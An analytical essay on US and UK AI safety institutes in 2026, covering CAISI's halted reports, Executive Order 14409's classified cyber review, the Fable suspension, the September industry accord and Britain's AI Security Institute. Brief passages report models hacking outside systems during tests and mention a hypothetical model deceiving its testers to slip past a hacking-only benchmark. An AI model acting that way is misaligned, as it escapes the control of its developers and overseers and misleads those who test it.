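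The administration ordered the halt for security reasons. Officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and a detailed report on what a model can do might help attackers as well as defenders. That is a good reason to withhold particular findings, but a less persuasive one for publishing nothing. CAISI could have left out the dangerous details and still told the public which models it had tested and whether it had found serious problems.

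The dispute was partly over jurisdiction. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought Order 14409 gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI days before the reported halt.

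Some of the objections came from Trump's own party. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". *CAISI Letter* (Senator Budd's office, 2026) supported the administration's efforts to secure critical systems and praised the NSA's expertise. Budd appealed to the administration's own goals, arguing that published findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His request had no visible effect.

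*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, though Budd had raised the matter two months earlier. When the story appeared on 8 November, the pause in publication had lasted five months and had not ended. The administration also refused to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

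The halt removed most of the public's means of checking the institute's work, though it did not cancel any agreement or close any office. An office that stored a model's weights could also stop releasing information, and the model's human trustees could then not confirm that the office still had the weights.

### "Super intelligence" and the White House

Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications. The order did not change existing laws, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to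 call AI ‘super intelligence’* that it also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

AI developers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Under the order, it also covers the ordinary software that agencies already use. NIST staff last edited *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's general web page on AI, on the afternoon after Trump signed the order. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some other agencies still used "AI", even though Trump had called people who avoided his term "the enemy".

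By 12 October the institute had taken the name CAISSI, its third in three years. Accounts of the September order describe a change of wording but no new tasks. The June 2025 statement mattered much more for the institute's work.

A change in who supervises the institute may prove more important than its new name. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions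 about CAISSI.

An informal arrangement is hard to challenge because there may be no document to quote. On paper, CAISSI still belonged to NIST and Commerce.

### Why it outlived the order

Trump's revocation of Order 14110 ended the order's instructions to NIST but left the agency in place. Congress founded NIST in 1901 under another name, and it has its own legal basis and budget. Commerce had put the institute inside NIST, so closing it would have required a separate decision. The January 2025 orders required officials to review work under Order 14110, which could have led to closure, but Lutnick chose to keep the institute and change its task.

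He had practical reasons to do so. The institute already had agreements with two leading developers and staff who knew how to test their models. Its evaluations of Chinese systems supported the administration's aim of staying ahead of China. The AI companies also seem to have valued it, judging by OpenAI's calls for more support.

Its budget was also small. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. The Associated Press put this at about one eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body. The comparison does not show that anyone cut the American budget, and a small budget does not in itself break a promise. But a body of that size had little spare capacity when staff left, and the Associated Press noted that people had been leaving.

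No founding statute fixed the institute's name, tasks or leadership, so Lutnick could rewrite its mission in a press statement. Officials could drop one director within days and leave the post without a permanent holder after the next one resigned. They could stop the public reports and bring the institute's leaders under White House supervision. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress, or even the public procedure for repealing a regulation.

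The institute's yearly funding gave it some protection, because Congress had at least acknowledged it by paying for it. But Congress can drop that funding from the next budget, and funding an institute does little to settle how independently it should work.

### Has the commitment survived?

Much of the evidence up to May 2026 suggests that the institute's core work continued and even grew. The number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five under Trump, and testers could examine models without their safeguards. Reuters described CAISSI in October as part of the administration's system for testing frontier models before release. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to Trump could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. A technical office that can quickly warn the president's advisers may prevent more harm than an independent one whose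 warnings nobody in power reads.

There is less evidence about the period after the June halt. NIST's total of more than 40 evaluations dates from May and covers the institute's whole history, so it does not show whether testing sped up or slowed down under Trump. Gizmodo's statement that internal testing would continue was a forecast based on anonymous sources. People outside government had little way to judge CAISSI's work in the second half of 2026, which may well have been its best.

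Critics of the new arrangement think the institute has kept its name but lost its independence and openness. They worry that White House officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press story does not cite a case of this, but the institute's silence would make any such case hard to detect.

The charge that CAISI became less open is stronger than the charge that it lost its independence. It published its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation on 1 May 2026, and by November it had stopped publishing its research. Its loss of independence is a matter of degree. CAISI had always answered to a department whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of Commerce. It did have some distance from the White House and a custom of letting technical staff reach and publish their own conclusions.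 Both were advantages, but neither had much legal protection.

The two views also differ on whom the commitment was meant to benefit. Trump's officials probably kept any commitment to tell the government what frontier models can do, and may have improved on it, but by the summer of 2026 they had broken any commitment to also tell the public.

### Bills to give it a founding statute

Members of both parties have tried to write the institute into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI in the previous Congress, announced plans to make the institute's work permanent, MeriTalk reported. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have written the centre into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft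 proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, advanced further. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, about two weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt to public reports. The bill would rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the abbreviation CAISI. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the existing sum but about a quarter of the UK institute's budget.

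Obernolte himself called that amount "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. According to Roll Call, he withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but did not want the question to hold up the bill. Either figure would only have authorised funding, which Congress would still have had to provide through later spending laws.

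Obernolte and Trahan later introduced another part of their draft as a separate bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large AI developers. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described the wider draft as the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation.

A founding statute would stop a Commerce Secretary from unilaterally closing the institute or rewriting its legal duties. Its effect on the problems of 2026 would depend on the details. To prevent another halt like the one in June, Congress would have to require public reports, with an exception for dangerous information. Congress could give the director a fixed term, but a president could still leave the post empty. Congress would also have to keep funding the institute every year.

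No bill to establish the institute had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

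## The UK AI Safety Institute and the international network

Britain's AI Security Institute has no founding statute either, and it too has changed its name and moved closer to the head of government. Elections explain little of this. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept it after winning the general election of July 2024, then renamed it in February 2025. The government has since given it more money and a more prominent role, but has not passed the law on the most powerful AI models that Labour promised in 2024.

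### One institute under three prime ministers

The UK AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce that Sunak's government set up in April 2023. The government backed it with £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The institute's founding paper listed four subjects for testing: capabilities people could misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of human control. The institute sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so Sunak did not need an Act of Parliament to create it.

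Keir Starmer's Labour government could have closed the institute just as easily, but kept it and its chair. The Carnegie Endowment commentary *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) describes three years of steady building on AI across Conservative and Labour governments. It counts the institute among the main assets that Andy Burnham inherited when he replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, without a general election.

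### What changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, Starmer's Technology Secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, introduced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, including on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

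| Subject | Before 14 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Cyberattacks | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Included | Absent from the press release, but present in Kyle's speech |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Set aside |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Included | No specific mention |

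The entry on human control caused some confusion. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, a Fortune article first published hours before Peter Kyle's Munich speech, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the danger of AI "running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, which mentions only dangers from people misusing AI. But in the speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days later Kyle (2025) repeated the point in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

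Kyle's account of bias is harder to accept. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) maintained that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". Hogarth likewise said that the focus had been on security from the start. But effects on society had been one of the institute's four founding subjects, and Meyer points out that Sunak had given the institute this work and that it had invited grant applications on these topics. Bias may never have taken up much of the staff's time, but it was part of their job until Kyle removed it in February 2025.

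Kyle told Onwurah that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance (checking that AI systems are trustworthy) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The challenge was a competition for up to £400,000 that the Conservatives had opened in October 2023, so it hardly replaced what the institute was giving up, and the department lasted only another 17 months.

### Has the work changed?

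The institute's record since then mostly supports Kyle on technical safety. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Anthropic and Amazon were among the partners that helped pay for it. The fund suggests that the institute was still concerned about misaligned AI.

The AI Security Institute was still working on the subject in November 2026. Its *Technical primer* explains how companies use AI to build the next generation of AI, and how this could in principle reach a stage where people play little or no part. The same day, the institute's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) at Burnham's request. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times,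 2026), the institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. By then, the American institute had not published its research for more than five months.

The institute also continued some research on society. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by institute researcher Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, tested how well chatbots could change political opinions in experiments with nearly 77,000 British participants. Meyer thought the institute had dropped manipulation of public opinion, among other subjects, but this work continued, and the clearest loss was research on bias.

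The institute's funding supports the same conclusion. According to a comparison by the Associated Press, it has about £60 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million that October. If all of this is added to the existing budget, it would raise annual funding by about 40% even if spread over five years. It is still a plan, and a later Budget could reduce it. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute had over a hundred technical experts.

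### Critics of the security focus

One complaint about the AI Safety Institute's new name came from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London. He told Fortune that the government seemed to have stopped treating bias and discrimination as a priority, and that it might not address harms it had earlier promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. Kyle partly answered this in his letter to Onwurah by naming where work on those harms would go.

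The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of large technology companies, was more worried about what the UK institute would do in its new field. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military use of frontier models. She argued that these models have security weaknesses of their own and that adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute might investigate such risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear the models for use before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators kept well apart from partnerships with industry.

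The government defended its approach by saying it needed the companies. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading developers, because these partnerships let its scientists run well-informed tests. He also stressed that testing was not a barrier to selling a model in Britain. This explains why the institute stays close to industry, but it does little to address Khlaaf's worry about independence. The press release that renamed the institute also announced a deal with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, which gave the government a commercial interest in a company whose models it tests. However, Kyle also reported a result unfavourable to the industry, that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

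### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham abolished DSIT within days of taking office. The government divided its functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, received a seat in the cabinet. In Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026), Onwurah warned that the departments taking over DSIT's subjects might "lack capacity to give them the attention they need".

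The institute seems to have gained from the move. Burnham consulted it before he told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and he announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The American institute's leaders also moved closer to the centre of power in 2026, but the public learned of it through anonymous sources, whereas Burnham's government published the British transfer on its website. Four months later, the footer of the institute's web pages still described it as part of DSIT.

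That outdated line of text suggests a practical problem for a promise that has to last 20 years. If DSIT had agreed in 2025 to store a model's weights, a formal contract would probably have passed to whichever department inherited the work. An informal promise would have depended on an official remembering it and persuading a new employer to take it on.

### Testing with Washington's permission

The institute relies on companies' consent to examine frontier models, an arrangement that worked well for a time. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, under an agreement the two governments had signed that April. In 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

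Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time the institute had missed Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, also reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model. On 25 September Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The White House may also have influenced the Mythos 5.1 decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

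The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October Narayan said that the institute would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to MPs that the company looked forward to continuing its work with the institute.

In September, the British government wanted the tests and had paid for the staff to run them, and no minister had broken a promise. Yet a foreign government could delay the tests by making a request to two companies. A British guarantee to a model built by an American company would have the same weakness. If the weights were in California, the British government could keep a promise to preserve them only as long as the company and the US government cooperated.

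### The law that Labour promised

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, committed the government only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would come within the next year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers.

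Ministers did not introduce the bill that year or for most of the next. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told Labour's party conference in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. Training a model is not itself forbidden, though a developer that uses unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners. Copyright also does little about models trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence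 that the training took place there.

Narayan sounded more open to legislation on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". That month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article in UnHerd, describes it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and punish those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that Parliament would have about one day to examine it. By her account, the clause is the closest the government has come to keeping its manifesto promise, although it would work through a law about protecting essential services.

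The cyber bill had still not passed on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised that it would pass. It listed data centres and IT providers among the businesses the bill would cover, but did not mention AI developers. A day later, Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, noted that Labour was still refusing to commit to new AI laws.

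Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute. UnHerd (2026) reported that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

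The delay probably has more to do with money and access to technology than with elections or gridlock. Labour won a large majority in 2024 and could have passed a bill at almost any time. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation already slows their arrival. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. The figure for the European Union, which has a comprehensive AI law, was 11%. A government that fears losing access to the best models has a reason to delay regulating them, even if it has the votes to pass a bill.

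The lack of a law has made it harder for Parliament to get information from AI companies. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic about redacted passages in a report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it made the findings harder for others to verify.

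### Promises between states

Sunak launched the institute alongside an international agreement. At Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed them to cooperate and to meet again, but it had no legal force.

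The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies pledged to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their national testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, and the United States chaired it.

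The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, no longer had "safety" in its title. JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. About 60 countries and organisations signed the closing declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. American officials wanted to avoid excessive regulation, and according to Meyer, many observers had expected Trump's government to reject the references to inclusion anyway. Britain's refusal surprised people more. Starmer's government cited concerns about "global governance" and national security.

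Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit closed. Meyer saw both decisions as part of a British strategy to align with Trump. The timing is consistent with this, as is Kyle's insistence that the institute's scientists did not rule on free speech or bias, two subjects on which Trump's officials attacked AI policy. If Meyer is right, the American election affected the British institute. But this explanation is incomplete, because Kyle used the same speech to call loss of control over AI potentially catastrophic, at a time when Vance was telling governments to worry less about risk.

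The network's members also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had made the same change six months earlier. The network continued, with Britain as coordinator, and the new title describes fairly well what its technical staff do together. But governments commit to less under "measurement" than under "safety", because they can measure a danger without acting on it.

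The Bletchley promise that has lasted best is probably the governments' backing for a scientific review of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contribute to it, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments, and full editions appeared under the same name in January 2025 and February 2026. Governments can support the report and accept its findings without changing any policy.

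A signatory could move away from the Bletchley Declaration by no longer mentioning it, whereas it would have to withdraw from a treaty. Other states and the signatory's own citizens therefore had no date of departure to point to.

Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to reach a new agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact". He has proposed that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check the developers' work, and that AI should serve the public good. The institute is to draft international standards for the discussions. Any compact will need the support of the United States and of the British government, which itself refused to sign in Paris less than two years earlier.

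## The return of pre-release testing in the United States in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had revoked Joe Biden's Order 14110 on his first day back in office, a little over 16 months earlier. The new order brought back some of the content of Biden's order, but it was voluntary, covered a narrower subject and involved much more secrecy. Over the next four months Trump's administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model and wrote testing rules that it did not publish. Trump then signed a pact under which AI companies would police themselves.

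### The models behind the change

The main worry was hacking. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps whoever gets it first, whether that is a hospital repairing its systems or a criminal breaking into them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, links the order to growing concern that frontier AI could make sophisticated attacks easier and faster. Anthropic had said that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that Mythos helped inspire an earlier order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from.

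Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony. The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes Trump's decision to concerns that the order could make the United States less competitive in AI. According to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had intervened and reportedly warned him about the voluntary review. A blog post is weak evidence of what Sacks told Trump, but this account is consistent with the law firm's. The draft reportedly set a review period of 90 days, though this is less certain than the cancellation. If the figure is correct, the final order cut the period by two thirds.

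Trump signed the new version 12 days later. Policymakers already knew about the danger it addressed, since Order 14110 had required developers to report any tests of whether their models could find software vulnerabilities. But by 2026, a leading developer was saying publicly that it had built a model too dangerous to release.

### How section 3 works

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order's full text. Section 3 told the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to set up a review process within 60 days, by 1 August. It works as follows:

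1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, for models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, decides after consulting other officials.
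4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the chosen partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. They are also a maximum, so under the order's wording, a developer could take part and hand over its model for only a week.

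The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at it but very good at deceiving its testers would fall below the threshold, however misaligned it was.

Section 3 ends with an assurance to industry that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it is not a promise never to block a model, since section 5 leaves intact any powers agencies hold under other laws. Section 5 also contains the usual clause ruling out enforceable rights, so a company could not use the order to enforce the assurance in court.

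### The 2023 and 2026 orders compared

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Order 14110. It also describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI systems from cyberattacks.

| Point | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
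|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty | Compulsory reports | Voluntary participation |
| Models covered | Those above a published threshold of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model itself |
| Main dangers | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and loss of human control | Cyber threats |
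| Leading agencies | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Licence needed before release | No | No |
| Rights enforceable in court | None | None |

Cameron describes Biden's push for safety as voluntary too, but this overlooks the reports that large developers were legally required to make in response to Commerce's survey in 2024. Developers could decline to take part in the 2026 review.

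The new order asked for more than the old one in one respect, because a tester with access to a model can learn things that its developer's report leaves out. But the US institute already had this kind of access through its agreements with five companies. The main additions were the 30-day period, the NSA's role and the early access for trusted partners.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly. The review could also be too short to find the risks. The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies would find software flaws and coordinate repairs, but it provided no new funds, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027.

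Much of the testing work under Biden was public. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) listed guidelines from the US institute for preventing misuse of powerful models, and final guidance from NIST on managing the risks of generative AI. Outsiders could read these documents and point out mistakes, which they cannot do with a classified benchmark. But there is good reason to keep hacking tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published ones.

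Trump's order reused some of the content of Biden's AI policies, but he was still cancelling those policies that same week. On 5 June, three days after signing the order, he issued a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced Biden's. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the earlier memorandum "outdated" and said it imposed "ideological mandates".

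### The suspension of Fable

Within two weeks of the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a model already on the market. The Congressional Research Service describes the model, without naming it, as having advanced cyber capabilities. The libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) excerpts a Politico article that quotes Adam Thierer, a researcher at the think tank. Thierer said it was now clear that the government's vetting was "not voluntary at all". He objected that companies out of political favour could have to pull models from the global market late on a Friday afternoon. Other people Politico interviewed expected the government to start requiring licences, whatever the order said.

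The demand did not violate the text of the order, because Section 3 covered testing before release and Fable had already been released. The agencies also had not yet designed the testing process. The Congressional Research Service does not say which legal power the administration used. Politics may also have played a part, since the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, and Thierer thought that "taking down Anthropic" had become its first priority. But a model with advanced hacking abilities could have worried officials regardless of who made it.

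The episode is still good evidence that a voluntary policy gives little protection. A developer that read section 3 on 2 June as a sign that the government would leave its products alone had reason to doubt that by 15 June. The suspension also gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for the review, since they now knew the government was willing to force a model off the market.

### The unpublished August framework

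The agencies finished the framework for the voluntary review roughly on time. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House and agreed to it. On 10 September CBS News reported that the administration had still not published it.

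Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Under the framework Nolan describes, developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the planned release. Officials from across the administration then review it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

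During the review, the company's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. If so, the framework partly addresses a danger that many earlier proposals missed, which is that a developer can use a powerful model internally before anyone outside knows it exists.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By Nolan's account, that excludes the models that worry Washington most, those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some companies that work with open weights feared that the exemption would lead customers to prefer closed models with the government's approval.

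People who otherwise want different policies criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that favours enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Thierer, who wants less regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" that could become more burdensome than Biden's policy. Lori Trahan, the Democratic congresswoman who had helped draft a bill on the US institute, wanted a civilian agency to do the testing where people could question it.

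Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory should assess the standards. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

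Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Without such criteria, a bank or power company that the government turns down cannot tell whether it failed a security test or lacked political connections.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

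*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models did not hack anything unintentionally. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would then assess them. An independent board committee would receive all the reports and make sure the company fixed the problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

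The accord covers more dangers than Order 14409. It mentions biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and its reference to alignment revives something like Biden's concern about models that evade human control. But it has less legal support than the reporting duty that Trump cancelled in 2025.

The accord was a voluntary pledge, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it, and described the accord as a stopgap while Congress remained deadlocked. Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

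The agreement may involve some supervision. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. It also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The text of the agreement leaves open whether the steps could later become law.

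The accord's supporters disagreed about how much they had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu also mentions a same-day New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers can ignore a problem even after an internal team finds it. The accord's board committee is meant to address this, but it will work only if the directors are willing to overrule the executives.

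The outside auditor is a weaker check than it appears. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could therefore judge controls it had helped to design, or accept a narrow task that left out the biggest risks. Desai's company sells AI audits and might gain from stricter requirements, but the accord still lacks these definitions.

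### Who can check each promise

| Promise | What it covers | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Order 14409 | Government examination of covered models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | The NSA director, using a classified benchmark; developers see assessments "as appropriate" |
| Order 14409's assurance on licences | No compulsory licence based on section 3 | Anyone can read it, but nobody can use the order to enforce it in court |
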